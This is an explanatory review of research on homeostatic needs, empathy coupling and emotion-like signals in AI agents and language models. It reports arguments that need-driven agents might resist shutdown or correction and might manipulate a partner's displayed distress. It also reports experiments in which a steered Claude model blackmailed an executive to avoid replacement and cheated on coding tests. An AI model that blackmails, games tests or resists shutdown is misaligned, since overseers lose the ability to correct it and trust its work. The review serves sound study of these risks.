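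In this version, misidentifying a digit can't upset the network's regulation, because the effect always matches the prediction. The network can regulate its learning rate even if it recognises digits badly, provided it predicts some digits that raise the rate and some that lower it. Even predicting both kinds at random would benefit it. This removes most of the circular dependence that makes a system vulnerable. Part of it might remain, since a network that has learned badly may also be bad at estimating which learning rate suits it.

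The program that produced the results may differ from the printed outline. If the program applied the effect of the true digit, a mistake could push the learning rate in the wrong direction, and the comparison with coffee and beer would hold. Even then, the program would find a good rate mainly through the check against memory, so the coin-toss control would still be necessary.

The network also probably can't suffer lasting harm. At worst, its learning rate would fall to zero and it would stop learning. But it would keep predicting digits, and if it then accepted a digit that raised the rate, it would start learning again. In Christov-Moore and colleagues' terms, it would not have reached a state from which it can't recover. A starving animal, by contrast, eventually becomes too weak to eat.

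The link between digits and learning rate puts the network in the same position as an animal, which a defender could say is the whole point. An animal can't decide to have more sugar in its blood. It has to find food, and to do that it must recognise food. The experiment is a reasonable small model of that situation, but a classifier could set its own learning rate directly, and this one has to go through the digits only because Man and colleagues designed it that way. The experiment shows that a network can cope with this restriction, but it doesn't show that the restriction makes the network more intelligent.

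The results do support the more modest conclusion, that adding a need to a learner "does not necessarily impair its performance", though the need may not have been very demanding. They don't yet show that the machines proposed in 2019 would be more adaptable, because the classifier has no body that can tear and no map of its own condition joined to a map of the world. The results also leave open whose goals a machine pursues, since people choose the correct labels and supply a new one whenever the answer changes. To be robustly intelligent, the classifier would have to notice some changes without being told.

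### Regulating a network's units

Man and colleagues made the state of the whole network depend on what it recognised. Another line of work applies homeostasis to individual units within a network, as Di Paolo did with his robots' neurons. Biologists have found a similar process in real neurons. A neuron that has been too active for hours or days weakens all its incoming connections by the same proportion, which reduces its activity but preserves the connections' relative strengths.

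*Multi-Scale Temporal Homeostasis Enables Efficient and Robust Neural Networks* (Hakim, 2026) combines four kinds of regulation that work at different speeds. The fastest responds to runaway activity. It reduces the activity of every unit above 2 by 5 per cent when at least two of these conditions are true: at least one unit's activity exceeds 4, more than a quarter of the units exceed 1.5, the average exceeds 2, and the variance, a measure of how widely the values are spread, exceeds 3.

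The second kind imitates calcium, which helps to regulate the activity of real neurons. Each unit has a simulated calcium level *c* with a set point of 0.5. When the levels differ from the set point by more than 0.08 on average, the program corrects each one according to

new *c* = *c* − 0.12 × *σ*(4(*c* − 0.5)) × (*c* − 0.5),

where *σ* is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. For a level of 0.7, *σ* is about 0.69, so the level falls by 0.12 × 0.69 × 0.2, or about 0.017. For a level of 0.3, *σ* is about 0.31, and the level rises by only about 0.007. The rule therefore corrects an excess more than twice as fast as an equally large shortage.

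The two slower kinds of regulation change the strengths of the connections. One multiplies them by 0.996 after too much activity and by 1.004 after too little. The other reduces them by 0.1 per cent when performance has been poor for some time or when the connections have grown too strong or too uneven. A coordinating program keeps the four kinds of regulation from working against one another.

Hakim reports that the method improved accuracy in classifying molecules, graphs and images, prevented catastrophic failures and helped networks recover from disturbances. These are ambitious claims for one researcher's method, and other groups would need to reproduce them. Even if they hold up, they don't support the idea that a machine needs something at stake. The simulated calcium is homeostatic in that it is corrected towards a set point, but the network's continued existence doesn't depend on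 it. Nor is any object the network recognises good or bad for the network, and the regulation would work the same way whether the images showed digits, boots or tumours.

Most modern networks already regulate their units in a simpler way. Language models use layer normalisation, or a variant of it, which rescales the activity of a group of units at every step. In its basic form, it subtracts the group's average from each value and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the values are. Activities of 2, 4, 6 and 8 become about −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3, and so do activities of 20, 40, 60 and 80. This keeps signals from growing or fading as they pass through many layers. Large networks are hard to train without something like it, but few people would say that a language model has needs because of it.

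The claim that homeostasis makes networks robust can therefore mean two things. One is that a network works better when its units stay within a suitable range, which is well established and doesn't require anything to be at stake for the network. The other, which Man and Damasio proposed, is that a network works better when its own condition depends on how well it deals with the world. Evidence for the first isn't evidence for the second. The kinds of robustness also differ, since Hakim's regulation is mainly meant to keep a network stable when something disturbs it, whereas concept shift requires a network to give up answers that used to be right. A regulator that pulled every connection back to its old strength would make a network more stable but slower to adapt when the right answers change.

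## Agents rewarded for meeting their own needs

The digit classifier's need affected how fast it learned, but people still decided which answers were right. In *homeostatic reinforcement learning*, the agent's needs determine its reward. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) proposed the method to explain animal behaviour. Models of homeostasis explained why a hungry animal eats, but not how it learns the way to a distant berry patch. Reinforcement learning explained this learning, but not why berries are rewarding or why they stop being so once the animal is full.

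### Reward as a fall in drive

Keramati and Gutkin describe the body as a list of variables, such as energy and water. If *h*₁ is the current value of the first variable and *s*₁ is its set point, the drive is

*D* = (|*s*₁ − *h*₁|ⁿ + |*s*₂ − *h*₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/*m*),

with one term for each variable. The exponents *n* and *m* control how steeply the drive rises as the variables move away from their set points. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

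*r* = *D* before the action − *D* after it.

If *n* and *m* are both 2, the drive is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance from the set point. Suppose an agent needs energy and water, each with a set point of 10, and eating three units of food raises its energy by three. The table shows the reward for eating that food in different states.

| State of the agent | Energy and water before | Energy and water after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
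|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry, slightly thirsty | (4, 8) | (7, 8) | √(6² + 2²) ≈ 6.3 | √(3² + 2²) ≈ 3.6 | about 2.7 |
| Full, slightly thirsty | (10, 8) | (13, 8) | 2 | √(3² + 2²) ≈ 3.6 | about −1.6 |
| Hungry, very thirsty | (4, 2) | (7, 2) | √(6² + 8²) = 10 | √(3² + 8²) ≈ 8.5 | about 1.5 |

The same food rewards a hungry agent and punishes a full one. Severe thirst makes food less rewarding, even though the agent is just as hungry. Keramati and Gutkin cite similar effects in animals, such as a lack of calcium reducing the appetite for phosphorus and hunger inhibiting sexual behaviour.

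Straight-line distance is convenient for examples, but Keramati and Gutkin choose exponents with *n* > *m* > 1, which also makes the agent cautious. With a single need, *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, the drive is the square of the deviation. A constant deviation of 3 gives a drive of 9, while an even chance of 0 or 6 gives an average drive of 18. The agent therefore prefers a modest, steady food supply to one that alternates between plenty and famine. With straight-line distance, the average drive would be 3 in both cases.

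### Why maximising reward keeps an agent near its set point

A reinforcement learning agent usually *discounts* future rewards, multiplying a reward by a number *γ*, between 0 and 1, for each step it has to wait. If *γ* is 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps away counts as 8.1. Keramati and Gutkin proved that an agent that maximises its discounted reward also minimises its discounted deviation from the set point. If *D*₀ is the drive at the start and *D*₁, *D*₂ and so on are the later drives, the total discounted reward is

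(*D*₀ − *D*₁) + *γ*(*D*₁ − *D*₂) + *γ*²(*D*₂ − *D*₃) + … = *D*₀ − (1 − *γ*)(*D*₁ + *γD*₂ + *γ*²*D*₃ + …).

The agent can't change *D*₀, so it can increase the total only by reducing its discounted deviation, the sum in the last bracket. The proof fails without discounting, because if *γ* were 1, the total would depend only on where the agent began and ended. Starving for a week before a meal would then be as good as eating straight away.

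Because the agent takes future deviations into account, it can also learn to act before a need arises, which is called allostasis. In one experiment that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, researchers gave rats a signal before each daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days this drop gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the rats received the signal without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. A simulated agent learned the same response because it was penalized less for warming up early than for getting cold. Yoshida and colleagues compare this to fever, where the body tolerates a high temperature for a while because it helps to end an infection.

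The proof shows that reward and regulation can be the same objective, but not that an agent with this objective learns better than other agents. The learning algorithm is the standard one, and the designer still chooses the set points and exponents. Engineers already use *reward shaping*, which rewards an agent for progress towards a goal as well as for reaching it, and Yoshida and colleagues note that the homeostatic reward is closely related. A high drive does not necessarily mean that anything is at stake for the agent, because the drive is a number that the program calculates. The designer decides separately whether a bad internal state damages the agent.

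Keramati and Gutkin also considered how an agent could learn to avoid fatal states without trying them. They started simulated agents 30 units from the set point and let them move up or down one unit at a time. One agent never strayed more than 40 units from the set point in a million trials. Among 100,000 agents that ran for 1,500 trials each, the largest deviation was 61 units. Agents tend to turn back before they get far, and each time they do, they learn that moving further away was punishing. However, no deviation was fatal in the simulation, and a limit of 50 units would have killed at least one agent before it learned.

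An agent can also be wrong about what meets its needs. Food delivered into a vein reduces hunger but doesn't reward an animal the way eating does. Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain estimates from taste and smell how much a food will help, which would also explain why animals like saccharin, a sweetener without calories. A robot whose reward depended on a battery gauge would have the same weakness, because anything that raised the reading would be rewarding, even if it didn't charge the battery.

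### Whether needs fit into one number

Solms and colleagues object to adding needs together because an animal could then lower the total by escaping a fire while it suffocated. Measuring straight-line distance from the set points does not fully solve this problem. Suppose the agent with set points of 10 dies if its energy or water reaches 0. With energy at 0 and water at 10, it has starved to death, and its drive is 10. With both at 2, it is alive but its drive is about 11.3, so death counts as the better outcome under this formula.

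With *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, the formula correctly gives death at (0, 10) a higher drive, 100, than survival at (2, 2), about 91. But at (1, 1) the drive is about 115, so the formula again ranks death as the better state. Designers could fix this with a drive that grows without limit as either variable approaches 0. That drive would still be a single number, so the objection rules out a simple sum but not every way of combining needs.

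Solms and colleagues largely accept this. They object specifically to a "simple weighted sum", and say in a footnote that an agent must ultimately have one criterion for choosing between plans. Theirs is *expected free energy*, which is lower for plans that the agent expects to reduce its uncertainty and lead to the states it prefers. They add that the agent calculates it from a model in which each need remains distinct. Kolonin and Krykov (2026), in *Computational Concept of the Psyche*, likewise argue for a list of separate needs instead of a single measure of utility, but then propose "survival energy" as a "universal currency" for comparing them. An agent with one body can't walk to the food and the water at the same time, so it has to weigh its needs against each other eventually, and the practical disagreement is about how early it should do so.

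### A separate module for each need

Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) compared early and late combination in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*. Their agent moved around a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different place. It could see the nine squares around it and the levels of its own four needs. Each level started at 0.5, had a set point of 5 and fell by 0.004 per step. The agent learned over a single run of 30,000 steps.

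One version of the agent had a single neural network, which received one reward based on all four needs. The other version was modular, with a separate network and reward for each need. Each network estimated the value of moving in each direction, and the agent added the four estimates and usually took the direction with the highest total. Both versions had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters in total, so size does not explain the modular agent's better performance. Dulberg and colleagues had also chosen the discount factor that worked best for the single network.

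The modular agent needed much less deliberate exploration. Reinforcement learning agents usually start by acting at random so that they don't settle on the first thing that works. The single-network agent improved as this period grew towards 10,000 steps. With almost no random period, the modular agent did at least as well as the best single-network agents. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that pursuing one need also provides exploration for the others. When the agent is hungry, for example, the food network takes it to a place it would not have visited for water, and the water network learns what is there.

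Halfway through, the researchers fixed the fourth level at 20, far above anything the agent had experienced. The modular agent kept its other three needs under control, while the single-network agent's regulation of them was disturbed and did not clearly recover. This looks like good evidence that separate modules are more robust, but the reward formula may explain part of it. Dulberg and colleagues used *n* = 4 and *m* = 2. If the fourth need is stuck 15 units from its set point, the single network's reward for bringing another need from a deviation of 1 to 0 is

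√(15⁴ + 1⁴) − √(15⁴) ≈ 0.002.

The corresponding module still receives a reward of 1. The single-network agent may have neglected its other needs because meeting them had almost stopped being rewarding. A single network whose drive was the sum of the squared deviations would be a useful control, since its rewards would not shrink in this way. If it recovered as well as the modular agent, the modular agent's advantage would come from the drive formula rather than from having separate networks.

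Dulberg's group extended this work to a wider range of environments in *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023). Modular agents again explored without being made to and coped better when the environment changed. They also regulated themselves better than single-network agents as the number of needs increased. The paper attributes these advantages to built-in exploration and to more efficient representation, since each module has to learn only what is relevant to its own need.

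These results are useful for organising an agent with several objectives, but they don't directly show whether an agent should have needs, because both versions had the same needs. A delivery robot might benefit just as much from separate modules for speed, safety and careful handling, none of which is one of the robot's own needs.

### What Yoshida's simulated bodies learned

Naoto Yoshida of Kyoto University and his collaborators have trained simulated bodies with homeostatic rewards. According to Yoshida and colleagues, these agents learned to coordinate whole-body movement as a side effect of regulating their internal state, because they had to move to obtain food. According to *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024), the agents received information about their surroundings, body position and internal state, and their reward combined the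 homeostatic reward with a penalty related to the body's movement. The paper also reports that Yoshida's group found that a simple reward for capturing food did not produce homeostatic behaviour.

This shows that a homeostatic reward can train an agent to maintain its own body and that a badly chosen ordinary reward can fail to, but not that needs make agents more capable in general. An agent rewarded for every piece of food has no reason to stop eating when it is full, so it was likely to do badly on a test of staying near a set point. Christov-Moore and colleagues cite another experiment in which agents that used their internal state to switch between behaviours beat standard agents, with a larger advantage in complex environments. That experiment was also about homeostatic agents, and it compared ways of using internal information.

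A fair test of the advantage claim would use a task other than self-regulation. Researchers could give two warehouse robots the same network, amount of training and battery gauge. One would be rewarded only for delivering parcels, and would have to learn that a flat battery prevents deliveries. The other would be rewarded for meeting a set of needs that included battery charge and deliveries. The researchers would then change the warehouse layout and count the parcels each robot delivered. No published experiment of this kind appears to show the need-driven agent doing better with equal computing power, so the evidence from homeostatic reinforcement learning doesn't yet establish the advantage claim.

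### Coupling one agent's needs to another's

Agents that pursue only their own needs may neglect everyone else's. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), Yoshida and Man tested what would make one agent help another. Kingson Man also co-wrote the 2019 proposal for feeling machines. Yoshida and Man modelled their simplest experiment on studies in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, had food and at each step could eat it or pass it to its Partner, which could not act. Each agent's energy was either high or low, and at each step high energy had a 10 per cent chance of becoming low. The run ended if either agent stayed low for ten steps in a row.

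Yoshida and Man compared four conditions:

- **No empathy:** the Possessor knew and cared only about its own energy.
- **Cognitive empathy:** it could also see the Partner's energy, but its reward did not depend on it.
- **Affective empathy:** it could not see the Partner's energy, but half of the Partner's drive counted towards its own.
- **Full empathy:** it could see the Partner's energy, and half of the Partner's drive counted towards its own.

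The Possessor learned to help only in the last two conditions. With affective empathy alone, it passed food often, whether or not the Partner needed it, while full empathy led it to pass food more selectively, when the Partner's energy was low.

Seeing the Partner's need was not enough because, without coupling, passing the food carried a risk for the Possessor and brought it no benefit. An agent's drive was about 0.05 when its energy was high and 3.00 when it was low, a difference of 2.95. If a Possessor with high energy passed the food, it ran a 10 per cent risk of its drive rising by 2.95, an expected increase of about 0.29. Eating carried no such risk. With coupling, rescuing a Partner whose energy was low reduced the Possessor's own drive by half of 2.95, or about 1.47, which easily outweighed the expected increase. For an agent looking only one step ahead, any coupling weight above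 0.1 would have been enough.

Yoshida and Man found the same pattern in a corridor, where the Possessor had to carry food to a trapped Partner, and in an open field, where both agents could move. In the field, an agent whose energy fell too low could not move and had to wait for the other to feed it, so each had a selfish reason to keep its partner alive. Even so, neither learned to help without coupling. But each agent had only a 1 in 2,000 chance of an accident at any step, and the discount factor of 0.99 halved the value of a reward about every 69 steps, so a possible rescue far in the future counted for little. Agents that planned further ahead might have behaved differently.

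In these experiments, the simulation gave the coupled agents direct access to the Partner's drive. Yoshida and Man also tested whether an agent could infer that drive. Each agent displayed an "expression", a list of five numbers that depended on its internal state. The Possessor learned to read expressions by comparing its own expressions with its own internal state, then applied what it had learned to the Partner's expressions. The table shows the average run length in the corridor over 20 trials. Where it gives two figures, each is for a different way of giving the Possessor information about the Partner.

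| Condition | After learning to read expressions | Without learning to read them |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive empathy | 356 and 342 steps | 368 and 295 steps |
| Affective empathy | 2,147 steps | 1,628 steps |
| Full empathy | 2,625 and 2,812 steps | 1,125 and 1,182 steps |

With full empathy, learning to read expressions more than doubled the average length of the runs. With affective empathy alone, the benefit is uncertain because the 95 per cent confidence intervals for the two averages overlap. The method worked because both agents produced expressions in exactly the same way. A robot that used its own internal states to interpret a person's face could easily misread the person.

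Yoshida and Man conclude that an agent needs an internal motive to help, and their results support this. But they supplied that motive themselves when they added the Partner's drive to the Possessor's. It didn't come from the Possessor having needs of its own. An agent with no needs would also have had a motive to help if they had rewarded it for keeping the Partner fed.

### From mortality to care

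Yoshida and Man took the distinction between cognitive and affective empathy from *Preventing antisocial robots*, a 2023 article by Christov-Moore, Damasio and others. The article warned that robots able to recognise feelings without sharing them could behave like sociopaths, and it recommended building robots that were vulnerable and fully empathic. In their 2025 paper, Christov-Moore and colleagues go further, arguing that mortality itself can lead to care. In their view, a mortal agent's need to keep its options open teaches it things that carry over to new situations and also affects how it treats other agents, which can add to its options or remove them. Because cooperation keeps more options open than conflict in the long run, the agent comes to protect reliable partners and may even treat them as part of itself.

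An agent's *empowerment* measures how much its actions can influence what happens next. When each action has a definite outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can bring about. An agent that can reach eight different rooms has an empowerment of log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If someone locks all but one of the doors and the agent has to go through that one, its empowerment falls to log₂ 1 = 0 bits. A dead agent also has an empowerment of 0 bits, because it can't change what happens next.

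Keeping options open has drawbacks, so it isn't always the best way to survive. Koalas survive on little except eucalyptus leaves, although they have few alternatives if the trees die. To test whether mortality makes agents more adaptable, Christov-Moore and colleagues suggest simulations in which an agent's sensors wear out, its movements weaken as it runs low on energy, or its memory decays unless it maintains itself.

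Christov-Moore and colleagues say that cooperation benefits agents in "sufficiently interdependent" settings, and that taking options from others often backfires in an unpredictable world. This is reasonable for agents of similar power, but less convincing when one agent is much stronger, because the stronger one may be able to do without the others or control them. For example, farmers depend on chickens and keep them alive, but give them few options.

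Christov-Moore and colleagues cite Yoshida and Man's experiments in support of their account of care. The experiments show that coupling produces care, but they are some evidence against the idea that mortality does. The agents without coupling did not learn to help, even though they had needs, could run out of energy and, in the open field, sometimes depended on each other for rescue. Christov-Moore and colleagues could fairly reply that these agents looked only a short way ahead and were not maximising empowerment, but the link from mortality to care would still not have been tested directly.

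They also cite agents that try to keep as many different futures available as possible. These agents went straight to food when their energy was low and explored at other times. One such agent shared its environment with a "pet" and gave up some of its own freedom so that the pet could move about more, though nobody had given it an explicit goal of helping. This is more interesting evidence that care can arise without being built in. However, the agent did this when its representation of the situation included the pet's state, so the designers may have made the pet's freedom part of what the agent was trying to preserve.

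### Machines that protect themselves

A machine with needs could compete with people for resources. During a heatwave, for example, a data centre and a hospital may both need electricity for cooling. Omohundro argues that capable agents with almost any goal already have some reason to keep running, and an explicit goal of self-preservation would add another. Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that an agent motivated to persist "might resist shutdown or correction".

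How serious this danger is depends on the agent's objective. A homeostatic reward is somewhat reassuring because an agent with a set point can have enough. According to Keramati and Gutkin's equation, its total discounted reward can never exceed its starting drive, so it gains nothing from taking in more energy than it needs. But someone who stops eating when she is full may still fill her freezer, and an agent that expected shortages would have a similar reason to control a large supply.

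The homeostatic reward alone also doesn't always favor staying on. Suppose an agent's needs are met and *γ* is 0.9. If it keeps running, it might lose a unit of energy and regain it one step later, for a total discounted reward of −1 + 0.9 = −0.1. If someone switches it off and the program assigns no further reward, the total is 0. An agent whose needs are met would therefore do slightly better by being switched off, while one low on energy would do better by running until it had replenished its energy. This also helps explain why Yoshida and Man's Possessor neglected its Partner, since it lost no reward when the Partner's failure ended the run.

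Designers who want an agent to protect its existence have to add something, such as a penalty for dying or a goal of empowerment. This brings back the danger that the agent will resist being switched off. An agent that maximises empowerment has a strong reason to resist, because it has no influence on the future once it is off. Christov-Moore and colleagues expect such an agent to avoid drastic, irreversible actions, which would be a valuable safeguard. But in their framework, a state is final if the agent can't recover from it by itself, even if somebody else could restart it. The same caution would therefore also make the agent avoid being switched off.

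They give two reasons for accepting the risk. One is that a machine powerful enough to reshape the world but with no stake in it might be even more dangerous. The other is that machines that share our vulnerability would be easier to understand and might accept correction because they shared our priorities. Neither reason has much evidence behind it. A machine with no stake in the world could do great harm in pursuit of a badly chosen goal, but adding a wish to survive would not improve the goal. The vulnerability would also differ from ours, since a computer needs electricity and cooling but not clean air, food or sleep. Even people with the same vulnerability, such as survivors in a lifeboat with little water, may share the water or fight over it.

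Coupling is a more promising safeguard, because designers can choose its strength. With Yoshida and Man's weight of 0.5, an agent still values its own needs more than its partner's. If a unit of energy would reduce its own drive by 2 or its partner's by 3, it would keep the energy, because half of 3 is 1.5. With a weight of 1, it would give the energy to its partner, and with a weight above 1, it would value its partner's needs more than its own. A weight above 1 would be safer for people, but it would depart from Man and Damasio's proposal that self-preservation should rank above the machine's other goals.

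A strongly coupled agent could also do harm by reducing the partner's apparent distress without meeting the partner's needs. For example, an agent that relied on the partner's expression to detect distress might learn to change the expression. Researchers could test for this in existing simulations by giving the Possessor a way to alter the Partner's display. They could also give the Partner a switch that turns the Possessor off, and see at what coupling strength, if any, the Possessor leaves the switch alone.

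## Whether a value signal can do the work of feeling

Researchers gave needs to the agents with homeostatic rewards. Language models have no such needs, but they still have to choose what to write, when to stop and which details to treat as important. Affect helps people make these choices. If a simpler signal can guide the same choices in a machine, the machine can do without feelings, and perhaps without needs.

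### Five jobs of affect

Suppose a woman is looking for a flat. Theories of affect credit it with at least five jobs in her search:

1. It ranks her options, so that one flat appeals to her more than another.
2. It ends her deliberation. At some point she feels satisfied and signs a lease.
3. It directs her attention. A smell of damp worries her, and she looks behind the wardrobe.
4. It signals progress before the outcome. She grows uneasy as the landlord's answers get vaguer, days before the deal collapses.
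5. It sets how much she explores. When she is fed up with one part of town, she tries another.

Damasio's somatic markers mainly rank options and shorten deliberation. In Solms and colleagues' example of a burning building, the feeling of suffocation signals progress. Current AI systems perform most of these functions, but usually with a different part for each.

| Job | What does it in a present AI system |
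|---|---|
| Rank options | In a chess program, a value function. In a language model, the probability it gives each possible next word, which later training adjusts towards answers that people or automatic checks rate highly |
| End deliberation | A signal for the end of the text, which the model learns to produce, and a limit on length that the developer sets |
| Direct attention | The attention mechanism, which calculates how much each earlier word should influence the next one |
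| Signal progress | A value function, or a second model that judges unfinished work. Many language models learn without either |
| Set exploration | The temperature, a number that makes choices more or less random. The developer or user usually sets it |

An ordinary language model has no lasting state that does several of these jobs at once. Hunger makes a person value bread more, notice bakeries and cut a meeting short. A developer, by contrast, can raise a model's sampling temperature without changing its priorities. Separate mechanisms are easier to adjust, but someone has to make them work together.

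### What Sutskever said

The comparison between emotions and value functions comes from *Ilya Sutskever*, a conversation that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2025. Sutskever recalled reading about a man who, like Elliot, lost his emotions through brain damage. The man did well on tests but took hours to choose his socks. Sutskever wondered whether *pre-training*, a language model's initial training on text, could give the model what this man had lost, and said it "may or may not be possible".

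Patel suggested that the missing thing was like a value function. When he asked what emotions correspond to in machine learning, Sutskever answered, "It should be some kind of a value function thing," but added that there was no great analogy because value functions currently "don't play a very prominent role". Sutskever later said that perhaps the human value function "is modulated by emotions in some important way that's hardcoded by evolution".

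If an emotion is a value function, it estimates how well things are going, whereas if it modulates a value function, it changes that estimate, as hunger raises the value of bread. The second idea is closer to homeostatic reinforcement learning.

Sutskever also explained what a value function is good for. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, a language model works through a problem, perhaps for thousands of steps, and learns nothing until it receives a score for its finished solution. The training method then applies that one score to every step. A value function *V* provides a signal much earlier. After each step, the agent can calculate

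surprise = reward + *γ* × *V*(new situation) − *V*(old situation),

where *γ* discounts the future as before. Suppose a program puts its chance of fixing a bug at 0.6, then finds that its plan relies on a file that doesn't exist, and lowers the estimate to 0.2. With no reward yet and *γ* equal to 1, the surprise is −0.4. The program can learn at once that the plan was a bad one, much as a chess player who loses a piece doesn't have to finish the game to know she has blundered.

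Still, Sutskever said that anything a value function does, "you can do without, just more slowly". He was talking about the efficiency of training, and the claim is reasonable when a program can practise a task millions of times. But some tasks would take too long without a value function. A chess program could in principle play out every possible continuation, but there are far too many for any computer. Robust intelligence also has to cope with scarce attempts, where learning too slowly can amount to failing. An agent running a shop, for example, has only one shop, and if customers change their habits it must notice before the money runs out.

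Sutskever did not say that a machine needs to feel anything, and the equation above contains only numbers. He also gave a reason why evolved emotions might be hard to improve on. He thinks their simplicity keeps them useful in a very broad range of situations, including the modern world, which is unlike the one they evolved in. They can still go wrong, and his example was hunger, which guides people badly when food is plentiful.

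### A built-in cost, or reward alone

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, had already designed an agent whose values are partly hard-coded. His *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) describes a "cost module" with two parts. The *intrinsic cost* measures the agent's immediate discomfort, which for a robot might come from a low battery, excessive heat or too much force on a joint. The designer fixes this part, so that learning can't alter the agent's basic drives. A trainable critic predicts how much intrinsic cost lies ahead. The agent uses a *world model*, which predicts the results of its actions, to look for a plan with a low total:

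total cost = intrinsic cost + predicted future intrinsic cost.

In LeCun's design, the intrinsic cost plays the role of hunger and pain, and the critic is a value function that predicts future intrinsic cost. A robot with a half-full battery feels no discomfort in this sense, but its critic may predict a lot of discomfort if the robot sets off across a desert. LeCun expected machines of this kind to have something like emotions.

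Later research at Meta developed the world model much further than the cost module. In 2025 the company released V-JEPA 2, which learned from video to predict what happens next. A version of it controlled robot arms to pick up and move objects by choosing the actions whose predicted result looked most like a photograph of the goal. The cost in this system is the distance between the predicted result and the photograph, which a person supplied, so the system doesn't test whether a fixed set of drives would make a robot more adaptable.

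In *Reward is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton propose that all the abilities we associate with intelligence could arise from maximising a reward in a rich environment. Even a reward for collecting round pebbles might be enough, because to collect as many as possible an agent would have to recognise pebbles, understand tides, use vehicles and persuade people to help. If this is right, hunger is only one of many rewards that could produce intelligence, and the claim that intelligence requires needs such as hunger is false.

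The thesis does not specify how long such an agent would take to learn or where a suitable reward would come from. Ma and Narayanan add that the reward must be grounded in real-world utility. Peter Vamplew and colleagues object more directly in *Scalar Reward is Not Enough* (2022), where they argue that a single number combines an agent's objectives too early. If snow suddenly made safety matter more, a delivery robot that had learned only one total for speed and safety would have to relearn what each route is worth, while a robot with separate estimates could reweight them immediately. This objection applies only to a single reward and leaves open whether several rewards would be enough.

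### What Claude learned from human text

Sutskever's question about pre-training has since become easier to study. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, examined the internals of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. For each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate", the model wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics, about 205,000 in all. Each story had to show a character feeling the emotion without naming it.

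The researchers then recorded the network's internal activity as it processed the stories. They averaged the activity over all the stories about desperation and subtracted the average for all the emotions. The result was a *vector*, a list of numbers describing what is distinctive about the network's activity when desperation is relevant. They also removed patterns common in emotionally neutral text.

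To check that the vectors respond to meaning, the researchers gave the model a cheerful message from someone whose pain had gone after taking Tylenol. When they changed only the dose, from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active. The vectors also differed from one another mainly in valence and arousal, as human emotions do.

Next, Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the vectors affect the model's behavior. They used *steering*, which means adding a vector to the network's activity, or subtracting it, while the model works. The table shows the results of modest steering in two tests. In one, the model played an email assistant that was about to be replaced and had learned that the executive in charge was having an affair. In the other, it had to add up a list of numbers faster than was possible, but could cheat with a shortcut that worked for the test cases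 and gave wrong answers for other lists.

| Steering | Blackmailed the executive | Cheated on the coding task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| More "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Less "calm" | 66% | 100% |

The blackmail test used an earlier version of the model because the final version recognised the test too often. Across seven impossible coding tasks, steering raised the rate of cheating from about 5 per cent with desperation suppressed to about 70 per cent with desperation increased. A model steered towards desperation often cheated without writing anything that sounded desperate.

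The vectors also affected how the model ranked its options. The researchers asked it to choose between pairs of activities and gave each activity an Elo score, the rating used in chess. Steering with the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised the activity's score by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. By the usual Elo formula, an activity's chance of being chosen over an equally rated rival would rise from 50 per cent to about 77 per cent with the "blissful" vector and fall to about 15 per cent with the "hostile" one.

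This looks like part of what affect does, but it isn't a single scale from good to bad. Steering towards either happiness or sadness made blackmail less common. Steering strongly towards anger made the model tell the whole company about the affair, so it lost its leverage for blackmail.

Much of this seems to come from pre-training. The vectors' behavior and the model's preferences were similar before and after later training, except that the finished model had a weaker preference for harmful tasks. Training on human-written text therefore seems to have given the network something that helps it rank options, which partly answers Sutskever's doubt. It is unclear whether this is good enough to guide a long and unfamiliar project.

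Sofroniew and colleagues do not conclude that the model feels anything. They call the patterns "functional emotions" and say these may work quite differently from human ones. They also found no lasting mood. The vectors mostly follow whatever emotion is relevant to the next few words, whereas a person who gets terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. A separate detector, trained to find a speaker's underlying state, did well on text like its training examples, but on ordinary documents it responded to passages with little emotion. They allow that the model may look up earlier emotions when needed instead of keeping them active.

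Steering shows what happens when researchers change the network's activity artificially, so it is weaker evidence of how much the vectors matter in normal use. Without steering, the "desperate" vector was also more active on prompts that led to more blackmail, which is some evidence that it matters there too. But outside researchers can't inspect this model's internal activity, so they can't repeat the experiment on it.

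### Language models at the gambling table

The Iowa Gambling Task is a natural test for a system without a body, because Damasio's group designed it to show what people lose when they lose their somatic markers. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave an 80-round version to 120 people and five language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They reworded the instructions and changed the payoffs in case the models had memorised the original. All five models chose the good decks more often than the people did, and they learned faster.

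The models had one advantage in the comparison, because each prompt listed their earlier choices and results, while people saw the results as they came, along with a running total. Somatic markers are supposed to help when a player can't work out the odds, so a system that can see all the results at once may need them less.

Two simple formulas also did very well, and four of the models came close to them. One of the formulas, *upper confidence bound*, gives each deck a score, which in a basic version is

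average result so far + √(ln *t* / *n*),

where *t* is the number of rounds played and *n* is the number of times the player has tried that deck. After 40 rounds, the bonus is about 0.43 for a deck tried 20 times and 0.96 for one tried four times. The player always takes the deck with the highest score, so neglected decks get another chance. This short rule ranks the options and sets how much to explore. It shows that good play doesn't require affect, though it doesn't show how people play.

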